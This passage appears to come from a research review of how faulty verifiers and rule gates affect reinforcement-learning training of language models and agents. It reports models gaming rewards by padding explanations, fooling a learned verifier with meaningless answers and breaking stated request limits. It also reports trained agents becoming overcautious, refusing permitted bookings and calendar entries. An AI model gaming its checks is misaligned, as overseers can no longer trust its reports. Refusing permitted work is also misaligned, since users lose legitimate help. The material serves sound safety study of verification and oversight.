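These experiments are directly relevant to whether a trained model still needs checking, because a verifier can't catch errors that training against it has reinforced, as the blind-spot calculation showed. When only the verifier differs between runs, researchers can attribute the harm to the fault in the verifier. But most of these experiments use small models and short runs, and the researchers often design the faults themselves, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

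### A task with exactly computable reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses authorization policies, which are programs that allow or block an agent's actions. Each policy takes ten features of a request as input, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all and identify exactly which features determined a decision. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed from it.

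Suppose a policy blocks any request that sends credentials to an outside address. The minimal sufficient reason for blocking such a request consists of two features, the credentials and the outside address. The user's role is irrelevant. The model must explain the decision. *Precision* is the share of the features it cites that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. *Recall* is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that it cites, using whichever reason it covers best. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the two relevant features scores 1. One that also cites six irrelevant features has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.4.

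Arunkumar and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures whether an explanation matches the policy's reasons, not whether the model used those reasons.

The model had 4 billion parameters and scored 0.731 on policies it never trained on before reinforcement learning. Two runs of 150 steps with the exact reward raised the score to an average of 0.871.

The researchers then replaced the exact reward with faulty ones. A *sufficiency* reward checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features can't lower this score, so the model padded its explanations with them. By the end of one run, the sufficiency score was 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations contained no more words than before, so a length limit would not have stopped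 the padding.

An outcome reward, which checked only whether the model stated the right decision, failed differently. Nearly every attempt earned the full reward almost from the start, so the advantages were zero in 137 of the 150 steps. The model kept stating the right decisions, but the reward did not improve its reasons. The true score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it began.

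### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this without training a model. They generated explanations with known sets of cited features and measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, it rates the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. The outcome-only verifier rates almost every pair as a tie, so its selection error is 0.504, about chance. The sufficiency verifier's is 0.208.

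The table compares these errors with the true scores after training. Two scores mean two runs.

| Training verifier | Fault | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores padding | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
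| Recall only | Ignores padding | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Language model judge | Can misread which features are cited | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

(The judge's figure comes from a separate audit on the training policies, and the range for the outdated policy depends on which rule is missing.)

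Selection error is a useful measure because GRPO and similar methods compare attempts within a group, so a verifier that lowers every score by 0.3 leaves the advantages unchanged. The outdated-policy verifiers scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average, yet the models trained against them did about as well as those trained with the exact reward.

The direction of the error also matters. An *optimistic* verifier scores explanations too highly on average, and a *pessimistic* one scores them too low. Across 13 runs, the loss compared with exact training was roughly

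loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

where β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in half the steps, the formula gives a loss of 0.18 for an optimistic verifier and 0.08 for a pessimistic one. A plausible explanation is that optimism gives the model a wrong behaviour to aim for, while pessimism mostly wastes good attempts. The researchers fitted the formula after these runs had finished, and it predicts only about half of the loss from the outcome-only reward.

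They repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several other changes. The sufficiency reward did harm in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the harm was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Differences in numerical precision, the number of trainable weights and the amount of training did not explain the gap. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm than pessimistic ones, although the values of β did not carry over.

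One prediction about the starting model did hold. When the second model began with a score of 0.672, the sufficiency reward lowered its score by only 0.017. After more preparatory training raised the starting score to 0.764, the reward lowered it by 0.087. A model may need a certain level of skill before it can exploit a fault, so a verifier that was safe for a weak model could fail with a stronger one.

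### Verifiers for mathematical answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers that developers already used. Even with an answer key, a program may fail to recognize that two mathematical answers match, such as "180 minutes" and "3 hours". When the best-known rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems and wrote their answers in more varied forms.

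Huang and colleagues therefore used a small language model to recheck every answer that the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this hybrid verifier averaged 57.3% accuracy on six tests, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the small verifier on labelled examples. On the answers that the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Training against it nevertheless gave worse results. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o, acting as an independent judge, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The model had learned to submit text that the verifier accepted even though it had no mathematical content. Even the best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6%.

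The static test did not reveal the weakness because it contained ordinary answers, and training moved the model toward unusual ones. Huang and colleagues later tested verifiers on deliberately meaningless or misleading answers. Every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict accepted some of them. A verifier that gave its verdict directly was much harder to fool, and when they trained a model against it, the verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The original small verifier also failed many of these tests, even though the model trained against it had not exploited its faults. The researchers suspect that model was too weak to find them, which would fit the result with the two starting scores.

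### Random mistakes and repeated ones

These failures seem to contradict several reports that reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of verifier error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and randomly inverted the test results for whole groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model scored within one point of a model trained on clean results. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a somewhat larger loss is possible.

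The effect on the advantages explains why so little was lost. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p. When p is 20%, an attempt that should get +1 gets +0.6 on average, and training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At 50%, the average is zero. Rad and colleagues tested their similar theory on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose when the verifier's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate and fell when the false-positive rate was higher.

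Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they note that this doesn't represent persistent blind spots. They also replaced the random errors with a language model judge that predicted the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising after the true score had begun to fall. They made only one run with each judge.

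A wrong answer key is a persistent fault because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong keys as from correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined one of the datasets and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. With those removed, training on the remaining answers gave accuracy 8.5% to 10% lower than training on clean data, and no better than rewarding the format alone. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data.

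Zhu and Kang found similar harm from human errors. They corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. On the mathematics problems, the algorithms they tried for handling noise did not recover the losses.

Theory predicts this contrast with random noise. If a verifier randomly reverses 20% of its verdicts, a right answer still earns an average reward of 0.8 on every question, and a wrong one earns 0.2. If 20% of the answer keys are wrong, the reward is correct on 80% of questions, but on the other 20% a right answer always earns 0 and one particular wrong answer always earns 1.

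Even so, a persistent fault can be nearly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training against about three standard programming tests per task with training against about 105 extra tests per task. On the tasks where the standard tests were weakest, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

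The likely difference is whether the fault rewards a habit that works on every task. A wrong program that passes three tests earns reward only on that task, but padding an explanation raises the sufficiency score on every question. Egashira and colleagues found further evidence for this in arithmetic experiments where verifiers accepted any answer containing a certain word. A polite opening word did limited harm because the model could use it and still do the sum, but improvement stopped early. A word associated with programming led the model to write imitation code and invent its output, and accuracy collapsed.

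The initial error rate did not predict these results. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than the version that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm, probably because it consistently pushed the model's answers in one direction. False rejections usually only delayed learning. In an extreme case, a verifier rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese.

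How much error training tolerates also depends on what the model already knows. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared the Qwen and Llama model families under noisy rewards and other weak supervision. Further pretraining on mathematics made a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning much as the Qwen models did. A result from one mathematically trained model may therefore not apply to other models.

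### Are the reported gains real?

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also question the tests that show improvement after training. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they argue that three problems inflate many of the headline results.

First, many comparisons give the trained model more attempts than the base model, or use different prompts and settings. Tu and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions and averaged the scores from 32 single attempts. One model's score on AIME 2024 fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%. Other changes were smaller, and some scores rose, so the reported results are sensitive to test conditions but not uniformly exaggerated.

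Second, trained models are less likely to answer "I don't know." If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, training doesn't penalize guessing. On a set of factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter model left 1,136 unanswered and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that both answered, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. However, a version trained only on another model's reasoning traces left 102 unanswered, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 also answered more questions than the model it was built from, but its accuracy on the shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6% and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

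Third, some models have probably seen the test questions before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 80% of each problem, but none of the newer AIME 2025 problems. AIME problems are also harder, so the comparison is not exact, but Tu and colleagues found the same contrast in other Qwen models and not in a Llama model. Noise experiments that use Qwen models on older mathematics tests should therefore also be read with caution, because a model that has memorized an answer can produce it with little help from the reward.

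Tu and colleagues propose that researchers match the number of attempts, report unanswered questions and calibration, and include a test the model can't have seen. They accept that reinforcement learning works where answers can be checked. Their criticism applies less to the experiments with planted faults, which compare models trained on the same data and tested in the same way. It still applies to how far the results generalize.

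### Which faults a different verifier would expose

In these experiments, researchers used the better verifiers to measure the models, not to filter answers for a user. The results therefore show which faults are detectable but not how accurate the filtered answers would be.

Almost any independent check would reject the meaningless answers that fooled the fine-tuned mathematics verifier. A check that counts irrelevant reasons also easily exposes padding, but it has to report precision separately because a combined score can hide the problem. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real policies, the one trained on sufficiency still cited nearly everything. Its recall was 0.965 and its precision only 0.702, yet it had the highest combined score of all the models because most of the features in these simpler policies were relevant.

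A second check of the final answer would still miss lucky guesses. In *ContextRL* (2026), a reward model with additional context examined the outputs of a model during training and flagged 8.9% of them as lucky guesses.

The obvious second verifier for programs is a larger set of tests, which can remove bad programs but also reject many acceptable ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from its main model that failed the extra tests, and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the other failures came from errors in the extra tests, unusual inputs or time limits.

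The same study asked language models to find the wrong programs by reading them, without running any code. Each score is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On programs from small trained models, GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. But on their own programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62 and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another large model, scored 0.64.

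Exchanging programs between these two judges did not help, as all four combinations of judge and author scored between 0.59 and 0.64. This is limited evidence, from two models and one set of tasks, but it suggests that a judge from another company will not necessarily catch different errors. Both judges read the same code, and the remaining errors were hard to see by reading. Running the code on new inputs supplies information that neither judge had.

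Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier in one training step out of ten largely kept learning from halting early, and that preventing a collapse required it in one step out of two. In most cases, though, the model kept the habit that triggered the faulty verifier and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly every answer, so it would have been useless for checking even though the model was now good.

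The reverse can also happen, because a verifier needs different strengths for training and for checking. The outdated-policy verifier was harmless in training because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. But a runtime gate has to get each decision right, and removing a single rule changed between 2.3% and 10.1% of the policy's decisions. Selection error is a poor measure of how often individual decisions are wrong. To judge a second verifier for use after training, an operator would need to collect outputs from the trained model that the first verifier accepted, label them correctly, and measure the share of wrong ones that the second verifier rejects.

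## Experiments that train agents on rules and also enforce the rules

A runtime gate has to judge each action before it happens, and it can do this exactly only if someone has written the rule down. This is often possible for agents because their tool calls leave a log. A program can check the log to see whether an agent cancelled a booking before authenticating the customer, without interpreting the agent's reasoning. The same program can grade the agent's attempts during training, so agents with written rules offer the most direct test of whether training on a rule makes enforcing it unnecessary.

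Three groups ran experiments of this kind in 2026, all with fairly small models in simulated environments. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) added penalties for forbidden actions to a reward for the outcome. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used one set of formal rules as both a gate and a reward. Yu trained agents on a gate's verdicts and tested them with the gate off and on. Experiments like these can measure how often an agent breaks the rules as written, but not whether the rules match what an organization wants. An agent may also have few violations only because it has stopped acting.

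### When breaking the rule earns more

An outcome reward can work against a rule if breaking the rule produces better results. Shen (2026) built such tasks in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to complete computing jobs partly by itself and partly through requests to an outside service. Its instructions stated how many requests it could make, but nothing prevented it from making more. The extra requests produced real work, so the reward measured the work accurately but did not account for the limit.

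| | Untrained | Rewarded for work | Rewarded for work, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Each figure comes from 48 runs on 24 tasks. Rewarding only the work nearly tripled the violations, even though the rule was in the instructions throughout. Subtracting 1 from the reward of any run that broke a rule brought violations below the untrained rate. When the limit was higher, the penalized agent went past the old limit while staying within the new one in 93.8% of runs, compared with 68.8% for the untrained agent, so it had learned to follow the limit in force and not just to make fewer requests.

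Shen also gives the size of penalty needed to make compliance the best strategy:

λ > V_s − V_c

Here λ is the penalty, V_s is the highest reward available to a run that breaks the rule, and V_c is the highest available to a run that keeps it. If V_s is 0.9, V_c is 0.7 and the checker catches every violation, λ must exceed 0.2. If the checker catches one violation in five at random, the average penalty is a fifth of λ, so λ must exceed 1. If it always misses a particular kind of violation, no penalty is large enough.

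The agent trained without a penalty learned to break the limit even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded doing so. After 128 updates, it broke the limit for profit in 97.9% of test runs where that was possible.

An organization with many rules also has to choose many penalties. *CAPO* (2026), a study of prompt optimization for agents, reports that GRPO with fixed penalties improved accuracy in some settings but did not keep agents within their limits across domains. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead adjusts the penalty weights during training. The adjustments had little effect when the method added the rewards and penalties together before normalizing them, but worked when it normalized each separately.

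### When every attempt earns the same reward

Many rules do not affect whether an agent completes its task. For example, an agent can settle a billing dispute whether or not it obeys a rule against phoning customers outside business hours, so a reward based only on the outcome would be the same in either case.

GRPO also gets no training signal from groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. In groups of eight, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in about 66% of groups, and one that succeeds 95% of the time will pass every attempt in the same share. At a 50% success rate, all eight attempts have the same result in less than 1% of groups. Training on outcomes therefore provides little signal when the task is too hard or when the agent has nearly mastered it, although an agent that almost always succeeds may still break rules in every run.

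Li and Shi describe what a second signal has to supply. If O is the reward for the outcome, Φ is a score for the agent's actions, and β is the weight on that score, the variance of the total reward within a group is

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all attempts in a group have the same outcome, the first and last terms are zero, so the agent can learn from the group only if Φ varies. A penalty often varies early in training, because some attempts include a forbidden action and others do not. A progress score may be the same for every attempt. In one test on software repairs, none of the 156 attempts by a model with 30 billion parameters passed any hidden tests, so a reward for the share of tests passed would have been zero every time.

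Suppose four attempts at a server repair all fail, and two of them delete files they should have left alone. With outcome rewards alone, GRPO gives all four attempts an advantage of zero. Subtracting 0.5 for a deletion gives rewards of −0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, and advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. A penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. So even a tiny penalty has its full effect when every attempt in a group gets the same outcome reward.

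### How a penalty can teach an agent to do nothing

That effect becomes a problem if the two attempts in the example were harmless because the agent gave up immediately. They get an advantage of +1, so the agent becomes more likely to give up. Once it gives up every time, all attempts earn zero, so every advantage is zero and training can no longer make it try again. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

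An experiment in theorem proving was designed to produce the collapse. A 30-billion-parameter model lost reward for each proof step that caused an error and received none for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. Adding a credit for progress completely rescued one run, but the other two still collapsed.

The remedy penalizes specific forbidden actions, never a lack of progress, and keeps the outcome reward so that an agent that gives up misses out on it. It also rewards the required action, such as authenticating the customer. The method normalizes the outcome and action scores separately, and applies each penalty only to the tokens of the offending call so that it doesn't penalize the rest of the run.

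Rewarding a required action works only if the agent sometimes performs it. In one of Li and Shi's tests, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped these steps, the change appeared to succeed but had no effect. The untrained model never read the access file, even when instructed to, and every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely. After a single scripted demonstration, the agent learned the procedure and applied it to new examples. The full method therefore begins with a few demonstrations.

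On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every run. For models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the full method brought the rate close to zero while task success stayed high. Li and Shi then tried a more realistic benchmark, TerminalBench, where the agent runs real shell commands in an isolated system. Penalized actions included deleting entire directories and dropping databases.

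| Average of five training runs | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is well within the variation between runs. Violations fell by 82%, and the penalized agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive.

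However, both agents failed about 90% of their tasks. The result shows that an agent can do less damage while trying harder, but it does not show that a capable agent would keep its success rate under the same penalties.

Penalties helped less on an airline benchmark, where success depends on making the change the customer wants, because a rule can allow a change that is not the right one. Training on generic rules, such as looking something up before changing it, led the agent to stop acting. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this problem, but the agents trained on them never did better on average than an agent trained on outcomes alone.

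Li and Shi also replaced the rule program with the model's own judgement of its actions. In a customer-service test, this self-critic caught every violation but wrongly flagged about 6% of acceptable actions. Agents trained on its verdicts averaged 0.94 violations per episode and solved no tasks, while agents trained on the program's verdicts averaged 0.38 violations and solved 33% of tasks. The 33% figure is fragile because its standard deviation across three runs was 47 points, which is what one run that solved every task and two that solved none would give.

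### One rule as a gate and as a reward

Elkoussy and Perez write their rules in a form of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One of their examples is

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point in the run" and F means "then or later", so the rule requires the agent to follow every search with a citation. A program can check this against the finished log, but a gate can't enforce it during the run, because an agent that hasn't cited anything yet could still do so. A gate can enforce "authenticate before cancelling" by refusing any attempt to cancel first, since nothing the agent does later could correct the order. Gates can therefore enforce prohibitions and ordering rules, but a requirement to do something eventually needs a check at the end of the run.

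For training and evaluation, the rules produce a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules ÷ total weight of all the rules)

The weights range from 1 for exact arguments to 4 for the overall order of calls. Suppose a task has one rule of each of the six types, with weights of 2, 1.5, 4, 3, 3 and 1. An agent that makes the right calls in the wrong order breaks the rule for the whole sequence and the rule for a pair of calls, so it scores 1 − 7 ÷ 14.5 = 0.52. Partial credit helps a weak model learn, but it also lets the rules an agent follows make up for one it breaks. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the weights add up to 46.5, so an agent that breaks a single rule of weight 3 still scores 0.94, which would be misleadingly high if that one mistake was an unauthorized payment.

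### Warning an agent or stopping it

Elkoussy and Perez tested two gates on seven models that they had not trained. The *block-and-warn* gate blocks a call that breaks a rule and returns the reason, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it exactly. The other gate also blocks the call, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives compliance scores and the percentage of correct answers.

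| Model | Compliance: no gate | Warn | Stop | Correct: no gate | Warn | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8 | 91.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6 | 78.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
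| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4 | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 59.7 |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. For six models, stopping the run gave lower compliance than warnings, and for three it gave lower compliance than having no gate. It also reduced the number of correct answers for every model, since an agent can't recover from a mistake after its run ends.

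Average accuracy under warnings rose by about two points, but only two models improved, both greatly, and the other five got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became more compliant, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. Without a gate, it often reached the right answer by making calls in a different order from the reference solution, so the gate may have led it to abandon an order that worked.

The experiment used harmless arithmetic tools, whereas stopping partway through a real transaction can do damage, for example if the agent has cancelled one flight but not yet booked its replacement. The rules also came from a correct solution to each task, so a warning could hint at what to do next. A gate built from a general company policy would not contain that information.

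### Training on the compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez then trained a different model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short tasks. Half the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the answer, and a quarter from similarity to the reference solution. On the full benchmark, average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2%. The average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model had often kept calling tools without making progress.

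Some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar procedures. On 39 tasks built from two patterns that were not in the training set, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. With new names for the tools, it rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. On one kind of nested loop, the number of correct answers fell from six out of seven to one. The untrained model had apparently reached the right answer with short runs that skipped the loop, while the trained model attempted the full procedure and failed.

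It is unclear how much of these gains came from rewarding compliance, because Elkoussy and Perez report no comparison model rewarded only for correct answers. In their tasks, the rules describe the calculation that produces the answer, so a reward for correct answers would also encourage following the rules. In Shen's experiment, by contrast, breaking the request limit increased the reward.

The study also does not measure how training and the gate interact. It ran seven models behind the gate, none of which had compliance training, and did not test its compliance-trained model there. Comparing the two sets of results would mix the effect of training with differences between the models.

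### Turning a gate's refusals into lessons

Yu's experiments test the missing combinations. The gate is a program compiled from a written policy, with rules such as paying only recipients whom the user has named or paid before. The main tests come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains instructions that the user didn't give. An agent that follows these instructions will often break the policy.

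The training has two stages. First, an agent with 8 billion parameters attempts the training tasks with the gate off, and the gate program checks the logs afterward. The agent learns to imitate the runs that completed the task without a violation. In the second stage, the agent learns from only 113 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task, but one is compliant and successful, and the other is cut off just after a forbidden call. The training method, *direct preference optimization*, makes the better run more likely relative to the worse one.

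Yu also trained agents on pairs with other kinds of rejected runs to test whether the gate's verdicts mattered. The table shows results on new user tasks with the gate off.

| Training | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Imitation of compliant successes | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Then pairs; rejected runs failed without a violation | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Then pairs; rejected runs failed for any reason | 20.2% | 45.1% |
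| Then pairs; rejected runs broke a rule | 10.3% | 39.9% |

Violations fell as the share of rejected runs that broke a rule rose from 0% to 55% to 100%. This is good evidence that the agent learned from the policy information and not just from seeing more failures. However, the agent trained on any kind of failure completed about five percentage points more tasks than the one trained only on rule violations.

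The gate program supplied both the training signal and the count of violations, so an independent measure is useful. AgentDojo separately records whether the agent carried out the goal of the unwanted instructions, a measure this training never used. That rate fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Violations also fell from 34.8% to 16.7% on office tasks when Yu trained only on banking and travel tasks. In a second, smaller model, violations fell similarly, from 37.3% to 10.2%, but task completion also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

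### The gate before and after training

The next table compares the untrained agent with one of the trained ones, each with the gate off and on.

| | Tasks completed, gate off | Tasks completed, gate on | Runs with a violation, gate off | Runs with a refusal, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.5% | 32.2% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Trained | 40.0% | 36.0% | 9.2% | 8.8% |

Training reduced the gate's interventions by 78%, but without the gate the trained agent still broke a rule in about one run in eleven. The tests deliberately include misleading instructions, so the rate could be lower in ordinary use. Training and the gate each lower the rate of forbidden calls that go through by fewer percentage points when the other is already in place. Only the gate brings the number of these calls to zero, and it can do so even for agents without this training. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and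 colleagues, 2026) also found this with a formally specified gate.

The gate lowered task completion by 3.3 points for the untrained agent and 4.0 points for the trained agent, even though it refused few of the trained agent's calls. The 0.7-point difference is too small to interpret with only 23 separate user tasks, but it doesn't support the idea that training reduces the loss in task completion from a gate.

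### The airline test as a two-by-two

Yu ran another comparison on an airline benchmark, whose rules include that the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Yu measured the share of database changes that broke a rule.

| | Gate off | Gate on | Reduction | Share of violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.5% | 18.6% | 69.9 points | 79% |
| Trained | 40.9% | 7.7% | 33.2 points | 81% |

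The gate's benefit fell by 36.7 percentage points after training, so training and the gate are clearly substitutes by that measure. They hardly interact when the benefit is measured as the share of violations removed. Combining them gave the lowest violation rate, 7.7%, and dropping the gate after training would have raised it to 40.9%.

Some violations got past the gate because it used ten rules compiled from the policy, while Yu measured violations with a fuller set of 16 handwritten rules. Yu also read the policy as requiring a separate confirmation for each change, and the violation rates would be lower if one "yes" could cover several.

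The trained agent also made far fewer changes, 0.73 per run compared with 3.20 before training. Multiplying these figures by the violation rates shows that forbidden changes fell from 2.83 to 0.30 per run, while permitted changes went from 0.37 to 0.43. Training therefore removed mostly forbidden changes, and the percentages in the table understate the improvement.

Here the gate increased task success from 21.7% to 30.0% for the untrained agent and from 23.3% to 30.0% for the trained one. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden change often also makes the task fail. On AgentDojo, where an agent could finish the user's task and still do something forbidden, the gate lowered success.

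Several limitations weaken the evidence from this two-by-two comparison. The trained agent learned by imitating filtered runs from a larger model, so its improvement may come partly from copying a better agent. Its training data included runs of 10 of the 20 test tasks. Each cell covers only 60 runs, and the trained agent made about 44 changes with the gate off. If it made a similar number with the gate on, 7.7% is about three forbidden changes.

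### Learned caution and lost tasks

After preference training on the airline tasks, the agent made no changes in 60 runs. It had zero violations and completed 31.7% of the tasks, more than the untrained agent, because some tasks require no change. Neither figure alone shows that the agent had stopped making the changes that other tasks require.

The AgentDojo agents showed a milder version of the same problem. Permitted calendar entries in the travel tasks fell from 16.7 per 100 runs to none, and the agent went from completing 64.3% of the travel tasks that required an action to completing none. Overall success on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. Gains on office tasks hid this loss in the combined average.

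Yu also put the agent in 41 situations where it could use a tool in either a permitted or a forbidden way. Before training, it made the forbidden call in 56.1% of them and the permitted call in 19.5%. After training, it never made the forbidden call, made the permitted one in 24.4%, and made neither in 75.6%. It could tell acceptable payments and emails from forbidden ones, but it avoided hotel reservations and calendar entries altogether.

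An agent needs to see an action both when it is permitted and when it is forbidden to learn where the boundary lies. Yu found that this isn't always enough. The practice runs contained 25 legitimate calendar entries, but the agent still stopped making calendar entries. Rebalancing the pairs improved the office tasks but not the travel ones. Shen's agent was better at using actions once it had permission, perhaps because it kept earning reward for useful work throughout training, while Yu's agent learned from a fixed set of past runs.

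A rule's wording can also reward inaction. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule that every file or function named in an answer must appear in a file the agent had read. A refusal names no files or functions, so it satisfies the rule automatically. When they told two large models to follow the rule strictly, most of the additional compliant answers were refusals. Tests of rule-following therefore need to count permitted actions and completed work as well as violations.

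### When the gate itself is wrong

One of Yu's travel rules allowed a calendar entry only if the user had asked for a change, and the program checked for this by looking for any of twelve words such as "update" or "schedule". A request to "add an event" contained none of these words, so the gate blocked it even though it was legitimate. With the gate on, the untrained agent's success on travel tasks that required an action fell from 64.3% to 21.4%.

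The gate's mistakes carry over into training. Among the successful practice runs, 71 contained a call that the gate would have refused, and in 26 of those the user had asked for that call. The filter removed these runs from the examples to imitate, so the agent had fewer chances to learn that the action could be right. Mistakes are harder to notice when the gate allows a call it should refuse. It allowed payments to anyone already in the account history, even if the request had not come from the user. Neither the training nor the violation counts treated those payments as wrong.

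Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs through the gate before any training and checking whether it refuses anything users had requested. This takes little effort and found faults in three of the rules, but Yu trained on the rules without correcting them. Correcting a word list fixes a gate immediately, whereas an agent that has learned to avoid calendar entries will keep avoiding them until someone retrains it. The work has a single author and covers one family of models, and several of the comparisons rest on one training run, so other groups still need to repeat it with corrected rules and larger models.

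## Comparisons across models: does reasoning training make a second check less useful?

Training a model does not change a gate built from written rules. No such rules exist for most answers, so operators often ask a language model to judge them, and reasoning training can change the judge as well as the answers. Lu and colleagues compared 37 released models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to find out when a check by a language model is worthwhile.

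The models answered questions from nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and science. Each verifier saw a question and a proposed answer, reasoned about them and wrote "correct" or "incorrect". Besides self-verification, the study covered *same-family* verification, where the solver and verifier are different models from one series, such as two sizes of Qwen3, and *cross-family* verification, where they come from different series. Lu and colleagues counted the base and trained versions of a series as separate families.

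### What changed with reasoning training

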